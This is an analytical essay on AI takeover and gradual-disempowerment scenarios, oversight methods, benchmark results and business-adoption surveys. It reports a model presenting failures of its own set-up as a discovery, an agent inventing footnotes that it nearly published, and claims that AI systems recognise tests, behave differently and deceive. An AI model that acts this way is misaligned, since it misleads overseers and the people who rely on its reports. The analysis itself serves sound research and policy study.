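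People could also give up influence to AI assistants long before those assistants can do their jobs alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models, suggests that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If team members adopt an assistant's judgements as their own and the teams win most of the business, the work could drift away from human values even though a person still signs off on it.

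As with the dental practice's checks, whether people would hand control to weak AI depends on who pays for the mistakes. Suppose dismissing the freight managers leads to uncaught mistakes that cost $10 per delivery. A company that bears the whole loss then has costs of $97 per delivery, up from $95 with managers. If customers and bystanders bear half the loss, the company's costs are $92 and dismissing the managers is profitable. If better AI cuts the cost of mistakes to $3, dismissing them is profitable even for a company that bears the whole loss. Careless delegation to weak AI is therefore a danger mainly where others suffer the harm, while better AI gives every firm a reason to delegate.

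### Why competitors might act as one

Rival freight companies would still compete if AI ran them. Competition could make them all dismiss their managers without giving them a common aim, just as a drought makes many farmers sell their cattle. People could then lose control without any AI system or owner gaining it, which would be terrible but would not be unified control.

Shared interests could bring competitors closer to unified control. A law requiring human managers would hurt every automated company, so each would have a reason to oppose it. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes. Its companies competed for smokers, but all benefited from weak regulation. This is good evidence that rivals can act together on one issue, though it doesn't show that they would agree on how to run hospitals and banks.

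Systems built on the same model might also behave alike. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that they can all make the same error at once, and that a supervisor could mistake this for independent agreement. Identical errors can do widespread damage without any plan behind them.

The production web story also raises the question of why shareholders would tolerate it, since they need oxygen too. One company's shareholders might want restraint but fear losing business to others. Governments have often solved this kind of problem with a rule that binds every company, as they have with many pollutants. Critch therefore has to assume that governments fail to act and that the companies' AI systems have aims nobody intended. Critch also describes the companies' facilities as "well-defended", so the story ends up requiring an ability to defeat human resistance that it didn't require at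 the start. In another version, governments could shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them. Those people would then do some of the resisting, so the AI systems would need less strategic ability.

### Trading programs and the 2010 flash crash

In financial markets, separate programs already produce movements that none of their owners intended. During the flash crash of 2010, the stock market lost about a trillion dollars in roughly 36 minutes. Whittlestone and Clarke say that automated trading without enough oversight caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, say more cautiously that people think such trading played a part.

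Trading programs can cause a crash without a plan or any information about one another. Suppose that when prices fall by 1%, the programs sell shares and push prices down by another 0.8%, which triggers further sales. The falls of 1%, 0.8%, 0.64% and so on add up to 5%. If more programs follow the same strategy, each fall might instead trigger one that is 1.1 times as large. The total would then grow without limit, passing 7% with the sixth fall. A rule that halts trading after a 7% fall would stop the sequence, however many programs were still set to sell.

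AI doesn't need general ability to operate an important system. Trading programs that react to prices in a fraction of a second can't plan a political campaign or run a warehouse, but they can run a market from minute to minute because their owners let them trade faster than anyone can supervise.

But the flash crash doesn't show that narrow systems can gain unified control. The programs worked in one sector and traded for different owners. People also kept authority over the market and introduced new curbs, including circuit breakers, which stop trading automatically when prices move too far.

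A halt works well in a stock market because an authority can order one and investors can usually wait. Whittlestone and Clarke point out that in a war between automated armies, no authority can force both sides to stop. Even where such an authority exists, stopping can do too much harm, as it would if an electricity grid shut down for an afternoon while engineers looked for a fault.

### Authority without approving every action

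Narayanan and Kapoor think people and organisations can keep authority while AI does more of the work. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They expect capability to keep increasing but think people can prevent it from turning into dangerous power.

They prefer methods that require less attention than having a person approve every decision, such as regular audits, monitoring that alerts a person to unusual behaviour, automatic shut-offs and actions that people can reverse. If a person had to approve everything, in most cases they would start approving decisions without checking them, or a less careful competitor would win. A dental practice could let its booking assistant move appointments alone but stop it automatically after ten cancellations in an hour. If the software kept the old bookings for a day, the receptionist could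 undo any change without having to approve each one first.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to keep most such controls in place, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. In the freight example, market forces do this when the company bears the full $10 cost of mistakes, but not when others bear enough of it. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to address such cases. They cite industries such as meatpacking, mining and aviation, where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the costs. They admit that social media has gone differently, partly because it is hard to prove what harm recommendation algorithms do. AI that makes few mistakes but pursues slightly wrong aims is a harder case, because the company would see little reason to pay for supervision and would gain a market advantage by removing the managers.

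Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test a system on minor decisions before trusting it with major ones, so a system that took instructions too literally would fail early. Christiano's lectures cast doubt on this safeguard because, according to Gibbs, he said that AI systems can recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. A system could therefore behave well on minor decisions and badly on major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to look for signs of deception. This safeguard works only if detection improves at least as fast as deception, so the outcome again depends partly on capability.

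Another disagreement concerns persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, Christiano's scenario remains possible, because an AI system could recruit allies by offering them something they want.

The largest gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's case is military AI, which they deliberately leave out. An army risks more than a freight company does by supervising its AI too closely, because it may lose a war rather than customers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to accept automated defences for that reason. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of successful regulation also come from industries that a government could regulate, and no government can regulate its military rivals.

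### The order of events and the chance to turn back

In Christiano's scenario, AI ability jumps first, and AI systems take control of many sectors within months. People would have to act before the jump. After a successful takeover, they could regain control only by defeating the systems that had beaten them. Christiano doubts that people are ready to act that early. Each developer can argue that someone else will go ahead if it stops. He told Patel that AI companies' security is also too weak, so someone might steal a powerful system while its developer was trying to delay its use. He therefore wants developers to slow down now, and not train larger models, until they have the means to stop later.

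Gradual disempowerment would begin with widespread use of AI, and people would lose their influence later. They would have many chances to reverse it, but each would be harder to take than the last, and they might not recognise the final one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the decline in human control may be too subtle to notice until people have ceded their authority. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the decline by measuring what share of major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision.

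Interpreting such figures would still require a standard for deciding when people have lost control. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the danger to humanity's future arises when people permanently lose the means to challenge decisions and change the arrangements; dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control is not enough. By this standard, a country whose hospitals can't function without AI still has control if its parliament can both pass a law changing what the AI may decide and have it carried out.

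Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios show societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the protests, laws and conflicts that could slow or reverse the process. Jedlička also expects countries to differ, so there may be no single path. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the danger and stop it. They answer that pressure on one institution spreads to the others, which explains how opposition could fail but not why it would be so weak throughout.

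Resistance is more effective if it begins while people's work is still needed. While a port still needs dockworkers, they can strike to demand a say in how it uses automated cranes, but once the cranes work alone, they can only protest. People will have decades to organise if some human tasks remain essential that long, as Jones and Tonetti expect, but they may have only a few years if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly.

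Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI use to grow over decades while people improve their methods of control. For years, this would look much like the early stages of gradual disempowerment, since firms would hand over more and more work to AI in both cases. One way to tell them apart is whether people still overrule the systems, and what they lose when they do. A shut-off that a hospital tests every month, with staff who can take over, is good evidence that people have kept authority, but a written right to switch the system off is weak evidence if nobody has dared to use it for ten years.

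Delegation could also make a sudden takeover easier. A system that already runs payments, freight and electricity doesn't have to break into them, and people who have forgotten how to run them can't easily take them back. The systems in Christiano's scenario would have to be extraordinarily capable if they initially controlled nothing outside one company, but less so if governments and firms had already put AI in charge of much of the infrastructure.

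## Whether current models can do the work they are given

If AI spreads slowly because models lack ability, they should mostly fail at ordinary paid work even when nothing prevents their use. Researchers test this by giving a model a task from someone's job, with the files and software a person would use, and grading the result. A model that fails despite having everything it needs lacks the capability, and better management or a new law won't fix that. If it succeeds at work that firms still have people do, deployment is the more likely obstacle. It is hard, however, to decide what counts as everything a model needs.

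### An organisation that tried to automate itself

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and the design of experiments. Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, as well as its own workspace and Google account, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Each model had one attempt per task and no human help.

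Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best-performing models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. Epoch AI would still have rejected or sent back their work on every task, and the requirements they met may have been the easier ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models, although its own set-up had caused them.

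*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the same outcome from a November round with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard.

These failures are good evidence of missing capability, because Epoch AI had already chosen the tasks, opened its files and created the accounts, which are deployment decisions that other organisations hesitate over. But the evidence comes from one organisation and a handful of tasks, and a new employee could have asked questions and revised the work.

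Epoch AI also dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Its staff now partly automate that step. As Patel would expect, use followed soon after the model became good enough. But an organisation that studies AI is unusually likely to notice when that happens, and a bank might take much longer.

### Freelance projects that a client would accept

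The Remote Labor Index tests AI models on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients, worth $144,000 in total, according to the technology news site The Decoder. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours per project. Human evaluators compare the AI model's work with the freelancer's, and the AI model succeeds only if its work is at least as good.

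In 2026 the Center for AI Safety, the research non-profit behind the index, published results for three newer models. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. When the index came out less than eight months earlier, the best model had succeeded on only 2.5%. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so current models may well do better.

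The models had up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second AI agent criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Lack of access therefore explains at most a few of the failures. But Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that programs such as Photoshop don't run on the kind of system the models used, so the models had to work with less capable substitutes.

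Cost also matters. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. If every attempt cost that much, each acceptable result would cost about $950, while the original clients paid $600 on average. The true figure is lower because many attempts stayed under the limit, but a client must also check which results are acceptable. Continuing to hire freelancers could therefore be a sensible response to what the models can do rather than a sign of inertia. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, similarly think that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks.

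Even AI has trouble identifying which results are acceptable. When asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human evaluators did. A firm that used AI to check AI might greatly overestimate its system's capability.

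### Office tasks compared with experts' work

Models do far better on GDPval, OpenAI's test of 1,320 professional tasks from 44 occupations that involve mostly digital work. One task is to prepare a quote for a buyer of medical equipment. Professionals wrote the tasks and completed them, taking seven hours on average. As Epoch AI explains, an expert in the field then ranks the model's work and the professional's without knowing which is which.

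At the launch in September 2025, the best model won or tied 47.6% of comparisons on 220 of the tasks, according to Gizmodo. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, including 14 points from ties. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with tests and training data, lists later models at 79% to 86% on the public tasks.

The same models score only 58% to 65% on Mercor's extended version. Fable 5 has the lowest score of the five on the public tasks and the highest on the extended ones. The extended tasks may simply be harder, but the change in ranking suggests that some developers have tuned their models to tasks that anyone can download. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that the public test is inadequate, which is a reason for some caution about its figures.

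Brand and Burnham's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 had matched the experts on GDPval while AI's economic effects remained muted. This gap is not clear evidence that deployment sets the pace, because the test makes office work easier than it is. The model receives exactly the information it needs, never has to ask the client what the request means, and has no company policies or strategy to consider. Brand and Burnham therefore expect models with high scores to be useful for isolated tasks, while people spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

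GDPval still supports a narrower version of the deployment view. If a firm regularly produces self-contained documents like those in the test and has never tried a current model on them, the models' lack of capability is a poor explanation for why the firm doesn't use them for that work. But the test measures only what models produce, so it can't show how many such firms there are.

### Why the scores differ so much

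Fable 5 scored about 79% on the public GDPval tasks and 16% on the Remote Labor Index. Task length does not explain this gap well, although the Index's freelance projects took people about four times as long. Success on the Index did not fall as projects got longer, and in February the best model scored only 30% on APEX-Agents, a test of tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law that take experts about two hours. Models still fail to transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they finish some coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours. Within programming, though, longer tasks do tend to be harder for AI.

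Missing or disordered context explains part of the gap between benchmark scores. APEX-Agents mixes the relevant documents with files from unrelated clients and projects, whereas GDPval supplies only what the task requires. Brand and Burnham also note that the APEX-Agents tasks were revised to make them harder for models. The Remote Labor Index's task materials are as well organized as GDPval's, but its scores are much lower. Its projects mostly call for images, video or 3D models, and AI is generally weaker at those than at text.

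The standard of success matters at least as much. Suppose a report has to meet ten requirements, and a model meets each one independently 90% of the time. A grader who counts requirements would give it 90% on average, but one who accepts only a flawless report would pass it about 35% of the time, or 12% of the time if there were 20 requirements. The Decoder reports that Fable 5 led the field on AA-Briefcase, a strict test of knowledge work, but fully solved only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several documents.

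This also helps reconcile Epoch AI's results with the more favourable assessment in Mollick (2026), *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Mollick judges the model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He finds that its remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. A model can be almost expert in this sense and still fail to produce a report that an employer would publish unchanged. Mollick adds that using a computer is only one part of most jobs.

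Models score much higher on narrow tests with clear answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. The same model met 65% of Epoch AI's requirements and mistook its own error for a discovery. Developers can train a model on problems with answers that a machine can check, but it is much harder to reward a model for noticing that an experiment has gone wrong. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) found that, in a test of original AI research, recent models achieved at most 15% of the gain from a method that people had invented.

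Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many tests, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Yet Hong found that even the two models at the top of that index fell short of the employee standard on Epoch AI's own work. A record on such tests is therefore weak evidence that firms are failing to use useful abilities that models already have.

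### When a person can correct the result

Most of these tests require finished work in one attempt, but an employer can use a model that often fails if someone can catch the failures quickly. Suppose an expert takes seven hours to write a report and one hour to check a model's version. If the model succeeds 80% of the time and the expert redoes the failures from scratch, the average report takes 2.4 hours of the expert's time (1 + 0.2 × 7) instead of seven. *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2026) likewise suggests that models with human oversight could do such tasks faster and more cheaply than experts alone.

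If a model succeeds at a 29-hour freelance project 16% of the time and checking its work takes two hours, using it cuts the average time only from 29 hours to about 26. If checking takes more than about four and a half hours, using the model wastes time. A firm could therefore be right to use AI for reports and wrong to use it for animation, even though the model sometimes fails at both.

Failed work can still be useful if a person can repair it. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tested this in February 2026 by asking Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article that he had already written. He gave it the data and earlier articles as examples of style, then sent it about forty comments over two rounds. Claude added the missing graphs and links but made new mistakes, and Ho concluded that he would rather rewrite the article from scratch. The errors were small and scattered, so finding them took almost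 as much attention as writing.

Some mistakes also take effect before anyone can correct them. Epoch AI describes how Ho asked an agent to copy an article into the newsletter's publishing system. The agent invented footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent them to more than ten thousand subscribers. Agents have since improved at using computers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of such work, but it takes about 40 minutes per task. At that success rate, someone would still have to watch the agent when it does work that can't be undone.

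### Software developers with and without AI

Between February and June 2025, METR tested whether AI speeds up work that a person directs. Experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), and the developers had substantially overestimated how much it would speed them up. People can evidently be eager to use a tool before it helps them, so fast adoption doesn't prove that AI is capable of the work.

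That result describes the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so the trial alone does not establish that AI saved time.

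METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the other six. AI then saves 20% of the total time, but the trial finds no saving if the developer withholds those four.

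METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have added to the problem. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR therefore treats the trial as very weak evidence of how much the gain has grown, although it thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before.

These developers needed no employer's approval and already knew their projects well, so the slowdown in the first trial points to the tools, or to the developers' skill in using them, and not to a cautious organisation. Their later reluctance to give AI up suggests that people who face few barriers to deployment adopt a tool quickly once they find it useful. However, their enthusiasm doesn't measure the benefit, since the first group had misjudged it.

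### Context that an employer could supply

Those who think deployment decisions limit AI's spread can reply that the models failed because the tests left out what an employer could easily provide, such as the company's past work, its unwritten rules and a colleague to ask. Some evidence supports this. Patwardhan et al. found that models did better on GDPval when given more context, and Ho thought Claude's article suffered partly because Claude had too little information about his preferences. If written instructions would fix such failures, the employer's decision not to write them is part of the cause.

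But some of the failures had little to do with missing information. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its style when it asked for a graphic, and the model still crammed too much into the chart. An Epoch AI designer produced a clean, simple one. GPT-6 Astra failed to notice that its experiment had cut off the answers, which it could have seen without knowing anything about Epoch AI.

Patel would add that picking up such context on the job is itself an ability. A model that needs every preference written down lacks this ability, which a new employee has, even if the model performs just as well once it has the list.

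Whether the obstacle is capability or deployment can depend on how often the work recurs. Suppose it takes 40 hours to write and test instructions that let a model draft an article to a magazine's standard, and each draft then saves two hours. The magazine recovers the 40 hours after 20 articles. If it publishes 200 articles a year and has never written such instructions, it has a deployment problem. If it publishes five a year, waiting for a better model is reasonable. With a model that could learn the style from two hours of corrections, the magazine would recover its time on the first article.

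## How uptake differs among organisations with the same models

Almost any organisation can buy the leading AI models, so surveys of who uses AI can help test whether deployment decisions determine how fast it spreads. The organisations compared must do similar work, since a bricklaying firm that does not use AI may have little use for it.

### What counts as using AI

*Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) is based on telephone interviews with 3,503 UK businesses between January and April. Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* that 32% were using at least one AI technology, up from 16% the year before.

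The UK's Office for National Statistics gives businesses a list of technologies, such as language models and image processing, and counts every business that uses at least one. Among businesses with ten or more employees, the share rose from about 12% in September 2023 to 35% in June 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) draws on a survey asking whether a business used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. Human Resources Director's *AI adoption matures, but still uneven in OECD firms* (2026) reports November figures from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

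| Survey | All firms | Large firms | Information sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, from Ingham | 32% | 52% | 61% |
| ONS, June 2026 | 35% (ten or more employees) | 49% | 58% |
| U.S. Census Bureau, to May 2026 | 20% | 37% | 40% |
| OECD, from Human Resources Director | 20% | 52% | – |

These figures are useful for comparing firms within one survey, but not for comparing countries, because the surveys measure AI use differently. The American survey doesn't count a firm that last used AI a month ago, and the British survey lists technologies, which may remind managers of uses that American managers forget. British firms seem to be well ahead of American ones, but American workers are more likely than British workers to say they use generative AI. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 3,000 workers per country early in 2026, and 43% of Americans and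 36% of Britons said they used it for their job.

A change in survey wording can also look like a change in behaviour. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out a shop that only used a chatbot to draft emails. The measured share of firms using AI rose from roughly 9% in June 2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), to 17.3% in November, according to EIG, a US research group. Most of that rise probably came from the new question, since Bick and colleagues found that about five times as many European firms use AI for any purpose as use it for production.

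Measured adoption also depends on who answers the survey and how researchers weight the answers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of the firms used AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses Census Bureau data, finds that 18% of US firms used AI around the start of 2026, and that these firms accounted for 32% of employment. The first of these two US figures counts a dental practice with five staff as much as a hospital chain, while the second weights each firm by its number of employees.

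### Any use and heavy use

Most organisations that use AI do little of their work with it. TechInformed cites an estimate by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that Americans spent 5.2% of their work hours using AI in early 2026. If the 43% who used it worked average hours, they spent about 12% of their work time using it, or nearly five hours of a 40-hour week. The executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

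Surveys of firms also suggest that most adopters make limited use of AI. Among British businesses with at least ten employees, only 10% of adopters told the ONS that they used AI extensively, or 3.5% of all businesses of that size. The number of adopters almost tripled between 2023 and June 2026, but the average number of listed technologies each one used rose only from 1.4 to 1.6. In the US, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of adopters use AI in three or fewer business functions.

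Large firms' lead in AI adoption also disappears when only heavy use is counted. According to ONS figures, 49% of British businesses with 250 or more employees use AI, compared with 28% of those with fewer than ten. But 17% of the small adopters use it extensively, compared with 9% of the large ones, so heavy users make up between 4% and 5% of businesses in both groups. The comparison is rough because large firms were more often unsure how much they used AI. Still, greater resources may help a firm start using AI without leading it to use AI extensively.

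### Gaps between sectors and between countries

In the UK, 58% of information and communication businesses use AI, but only 13% of construction businesses do. A gap between sectors can't show whether AI is useful to fewer businesses in one sector or managers there are slower to adopt it. Suppose AI could benefit every information and communication business but only 22% of construction businesses. If 58% of the businesses that could benefit adopted it in each sector, managers would be equally quick to adopt and the figures would still be 58% and 13%. The figures could also be the same if AI suited every business in both sectors but construction managers were much slower to adopt it.

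The same problem affects comparisons by size. The Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* points out that large firms may have more repetitive work, such as handling thousands of invoices or customer inquiries, which makes AI worth more to them. It also suggests that AI use in a sector depends on how much of the work is already digital.

Countries are a somewhat better comparison, because American and European workers can buy the same tools at similar prices. On average, 32% of the European workers surveyed by Bick and colleagues used generative AI for their job, 11 percentage points less than in the US. The St. Louis Fed's *Why Does AI Adoption Differ So Much across Countries?* (2026) estimates that about 55% of the gap, or roughly six points, would disappear if Europeans had the same ages, education, occupations, industries and firm sizes as Americans. These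 differences account for the whole gap in Sweden, but much of it remains in Germany, France and Italy.

Employers' encouragement accounts for most of the remaining gap. American employers encourage their staff to use AI more often than European employers do, and adding this difference to the comparison raises the explained share of the gap to more than 95% in five of the six European countries. Good management also seems to increase AI use through encouragement. Workers whose employers reward performance and promote on merit use AI more, but the quality of management explains little more once encouragement and access to tools are taken into account.

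This supports the deployment view, but the calculation shows only that encouragement and use occur together. A manager who notices that half the staff already use a chatbot may write a policy encouraging it. In that case, American employers would encourage AI more because their workers already use it more.

### Similar workplaces in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) come closer to comparing like with like in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces about their use of AI and matched the answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers belonged to 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers, legal professionals and software developers. Earlier research had identified at least one task in each occupation on which a chatbot could save time.

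Where employers took no initiative, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work at least once and 7% used one daily. Where employers only encouraged use, these figures were 76% and 18%. The share who had used one at least once was 69% where employers only provided training and 57% where they only provided a company chatbot, so encouragement alone was associated with more use than a company chatbot alone. Where employers did all three, 93% of workers had used a chatbot and 28% used one daily. These estimates compare workers in the same occupation and of similar age, gender and experience.

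Firms that looked alike often had different policies. Characteristics such as a firm's age, size and productivity explain only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations. The rest could reflect managers' own judgement or differences that the researchers could not measure.

One such difference might be the work itself, since employers have more reason to encourage AI where it is more useful. But the results held when Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers who also had similar mixes of tasks. They also point out that encouragement should lower the average benefit among users, because it brings in workers who gain less, while those who gain most would have started anyway. Yet users at workplaces that encouraged AI reported larger time savings and better quality. This evidence is still weaker than an experiment, but it agrees with the experiment on startups in *Mapping AI into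 Production*.

Deployment decisions seem to explain much of the difference in who tried AI in Denmark, but less of the difference in how much people used it. Even at the workplaces that most encouraged chatbot use, 72% of workers did not use one every day. An occupation needed only one suitable task to be in the study, so many of these workers may have had no daily use for the chatbots of 2024.

### No measurable effect on pay or hours

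Humlum and Vestergaard also compared how the pay of users and non-users changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Comparing changes removes the influence of lasting differences, such as users having always earned more. They found no effect on pay or recorded hours two years later, and their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users and in each of the 11 occupations. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots also hired and dismissed people at similar rates to other workplaces.

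The first version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), had also found no significant effect on pay or hours. The March 2026 version does find one change: users were more likely to have moved to a new occupation, often in IT support or office work. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but too few people moved to raise the average. The data still end in December 2024, before AI agents became common.

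Chatbots may have saved time even though pay stayed flat. Bick and colleagues estimate from American workers' reports in early 2026 that AI saved 2.3% of all work time, or about 5% of users' work time. If Danish users had saved as much and employers had raised their pay to match, the increase would have been large enough for the Danish study to detect. But 85% of the Danish users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks.

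Some of those tasks existed only because of AI. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks that workers described involved checking AI output or making sure its use followed the rules, and 26% involved fitting AI into the organisation's work. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% had extra work because of AI, mostly due to their students using it.

Either limited capability or slow deployment could explain these results. If the chatbots of 2024 could do only small parts of a job, employers had no reason to change pay or hours. They would also have had no reason to if the chatbots were more capable but employers had not yet reorganised work around them. The study is better evidence about what makes people use AI than about why its economic effects have been small.

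### The reasons firms give

Firms mostly say that limited skills and doubts about the benefit hold them back. Ingham reports that in the British telephone survey, 67% of adopters and 78% of firms that planned to adopt AI cited limited skills or limited understanding of its uses. Among firms that had not adopted it, 65% saw no clear business case or proven return. According to Human Resources Director, the OECD also lists the cost of AI, the difficulty of connecting it to existing systems, and concerns about privacy and the law.

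These answers are weak evidence of causes, although they appear to support the deployment view. Two-thirds of adopters cited a lack of skills, so the shortage had not stopped them from adopting AI, though it may have limited how much they used it. Firms may also discover what they lack only when they try to use AI. The ONS found that 62% of businesses that cited a lack of expertise were training staff to work with AI, compared with 26% of those that reported no barriers. Firms that report no barriers may have overcome them, or may not have got far enough to meet any.

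The reason an organisation gives for not using AI can also fit either cause, capability or deployment decisions. Suppose a dental practice says it lacks the expertise to use a booking assistant. The assistant may work well, but nobody has spent an afternoon learning to set it up. Or it may need such detailed instructions that only a specialist could write them, in which case a model that the receptionist could set up by answering a few questions would remove the barrier. "No business case" is just as ambiguous, because the system may be too poor to pay for itself or the manager may not know what others do with it.

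In the British survey, the share of firms that said AI was not relevant to them fell from 51% to 38% in a year. The work of British firms can't have changed that much in a year. Either AI had become useful for more of it or more managers had noticed that it was useful, but the survey answers don't show which.

Regulation is one of the less common barriers that businesses report in the ONS survey. But the survey excludes finance, public administration, and publicly provided health care and education, where legal limits probably matter more than in most of the sectors it covers.

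### Software development and the search for jumps

If capability sets the pace, use should jump when a much better model appears. Software development is the place to check this, because models have improved quickly there and people have adopted them fastest. The information sector, which includes many software companies, has the highest use in both British surveys and is well above the US average.

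But software developers also face unusually low barriers to deployment. Their work is already digital, they can often install a tool themselves, and they can test its output and undo most mistakes before customers see them. CSIS's *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious About the AI Adoption Gap* argues that AI products outside software development rarely work unless they are adapted to the customer, especially in industrial firms. Both views would therefore predict the rapid spread of AI in software.

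In U.S. Census Bureau surveys, the share of US information businesses using AI did not change significantly between December 2025 and May 2026. The OECD found that growth in AI use in the sector had slowed in 2025, even though models improved a great deal. Yet by Todd's figures, revenue at the leading AI companies grew even faster in the first months of 2026 than in 2025. Much of that growth must have come from customers using AI more heavily, which surveys can't detect if they only record whether a firm uses AI.

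Firms' own plans provide another rough test, because a model that suddenly made AI worthwhile for many firms should push use above what they had expected. At the start of 2025, around 9% of US firms planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve notes that the actual rate by the end of June was in line with this. Around the start of 2026, firms' answers implied that 22% would be using AI within six months, and by early May just under 20% were. There is no sign in either period that better models pushed use above what firms expected, although firms may have allowed for better models when they made their plans.

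The studies of individual developers by He and colleagues and by Hua also found no clear jumps after new releases. But both measured output, and a developer could hand much more work to AI without finishing more of it.

The best evidence for the capability view is a slower change between METR's two trials. AI slowed experienced developers down in early 2025, but many developers in the trial that began that August no longer wanted to work without it. Better tools, together with growing skill in using them, probably explain the difference. A change in management can't, because the developers didn't need an employer's permission in either trial.

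A cleaner test would track weekly hours of AI use in one occupation before and after a major model release. If use rose equally at firms that encouraged AI and firms that didn't, the older model's capability would have been limiting use at both. If use rose only at firms that already encouraged AI, a better model would not have been enough to raise it at the others.

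## Whether law and liability hold AI back or give way

A manager's encouragement has little effect where the law reserves a decision for someone else. A hospital director who is enthusiastic about AI still can't let a chatbot prescribe drugs if only doctors may prescribe them. Judging how much such rules matter requires estimating what would have happened with better AI under the same law, and with the same AI under a different law.

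### Four legal brakes

A ban forbids a use of AI however well the system works. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, prohibits certain kinds of social scoring, and making the scoring more accurate would not make it legal.

A licence reserves an activity for people or products that have passed some kind of examination. A developer can get a product licensed by showing that it works, as manufacturers do when they apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medical device. Licences for people are a higher barrier, because no AI system can attend medical school or answer to a disciplinary board. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay predicts that such rules will keep AI's spread slow wherever mistakes are serious. It also says there is a credible concern that existing rules may lead to "runaway bureaucracy".

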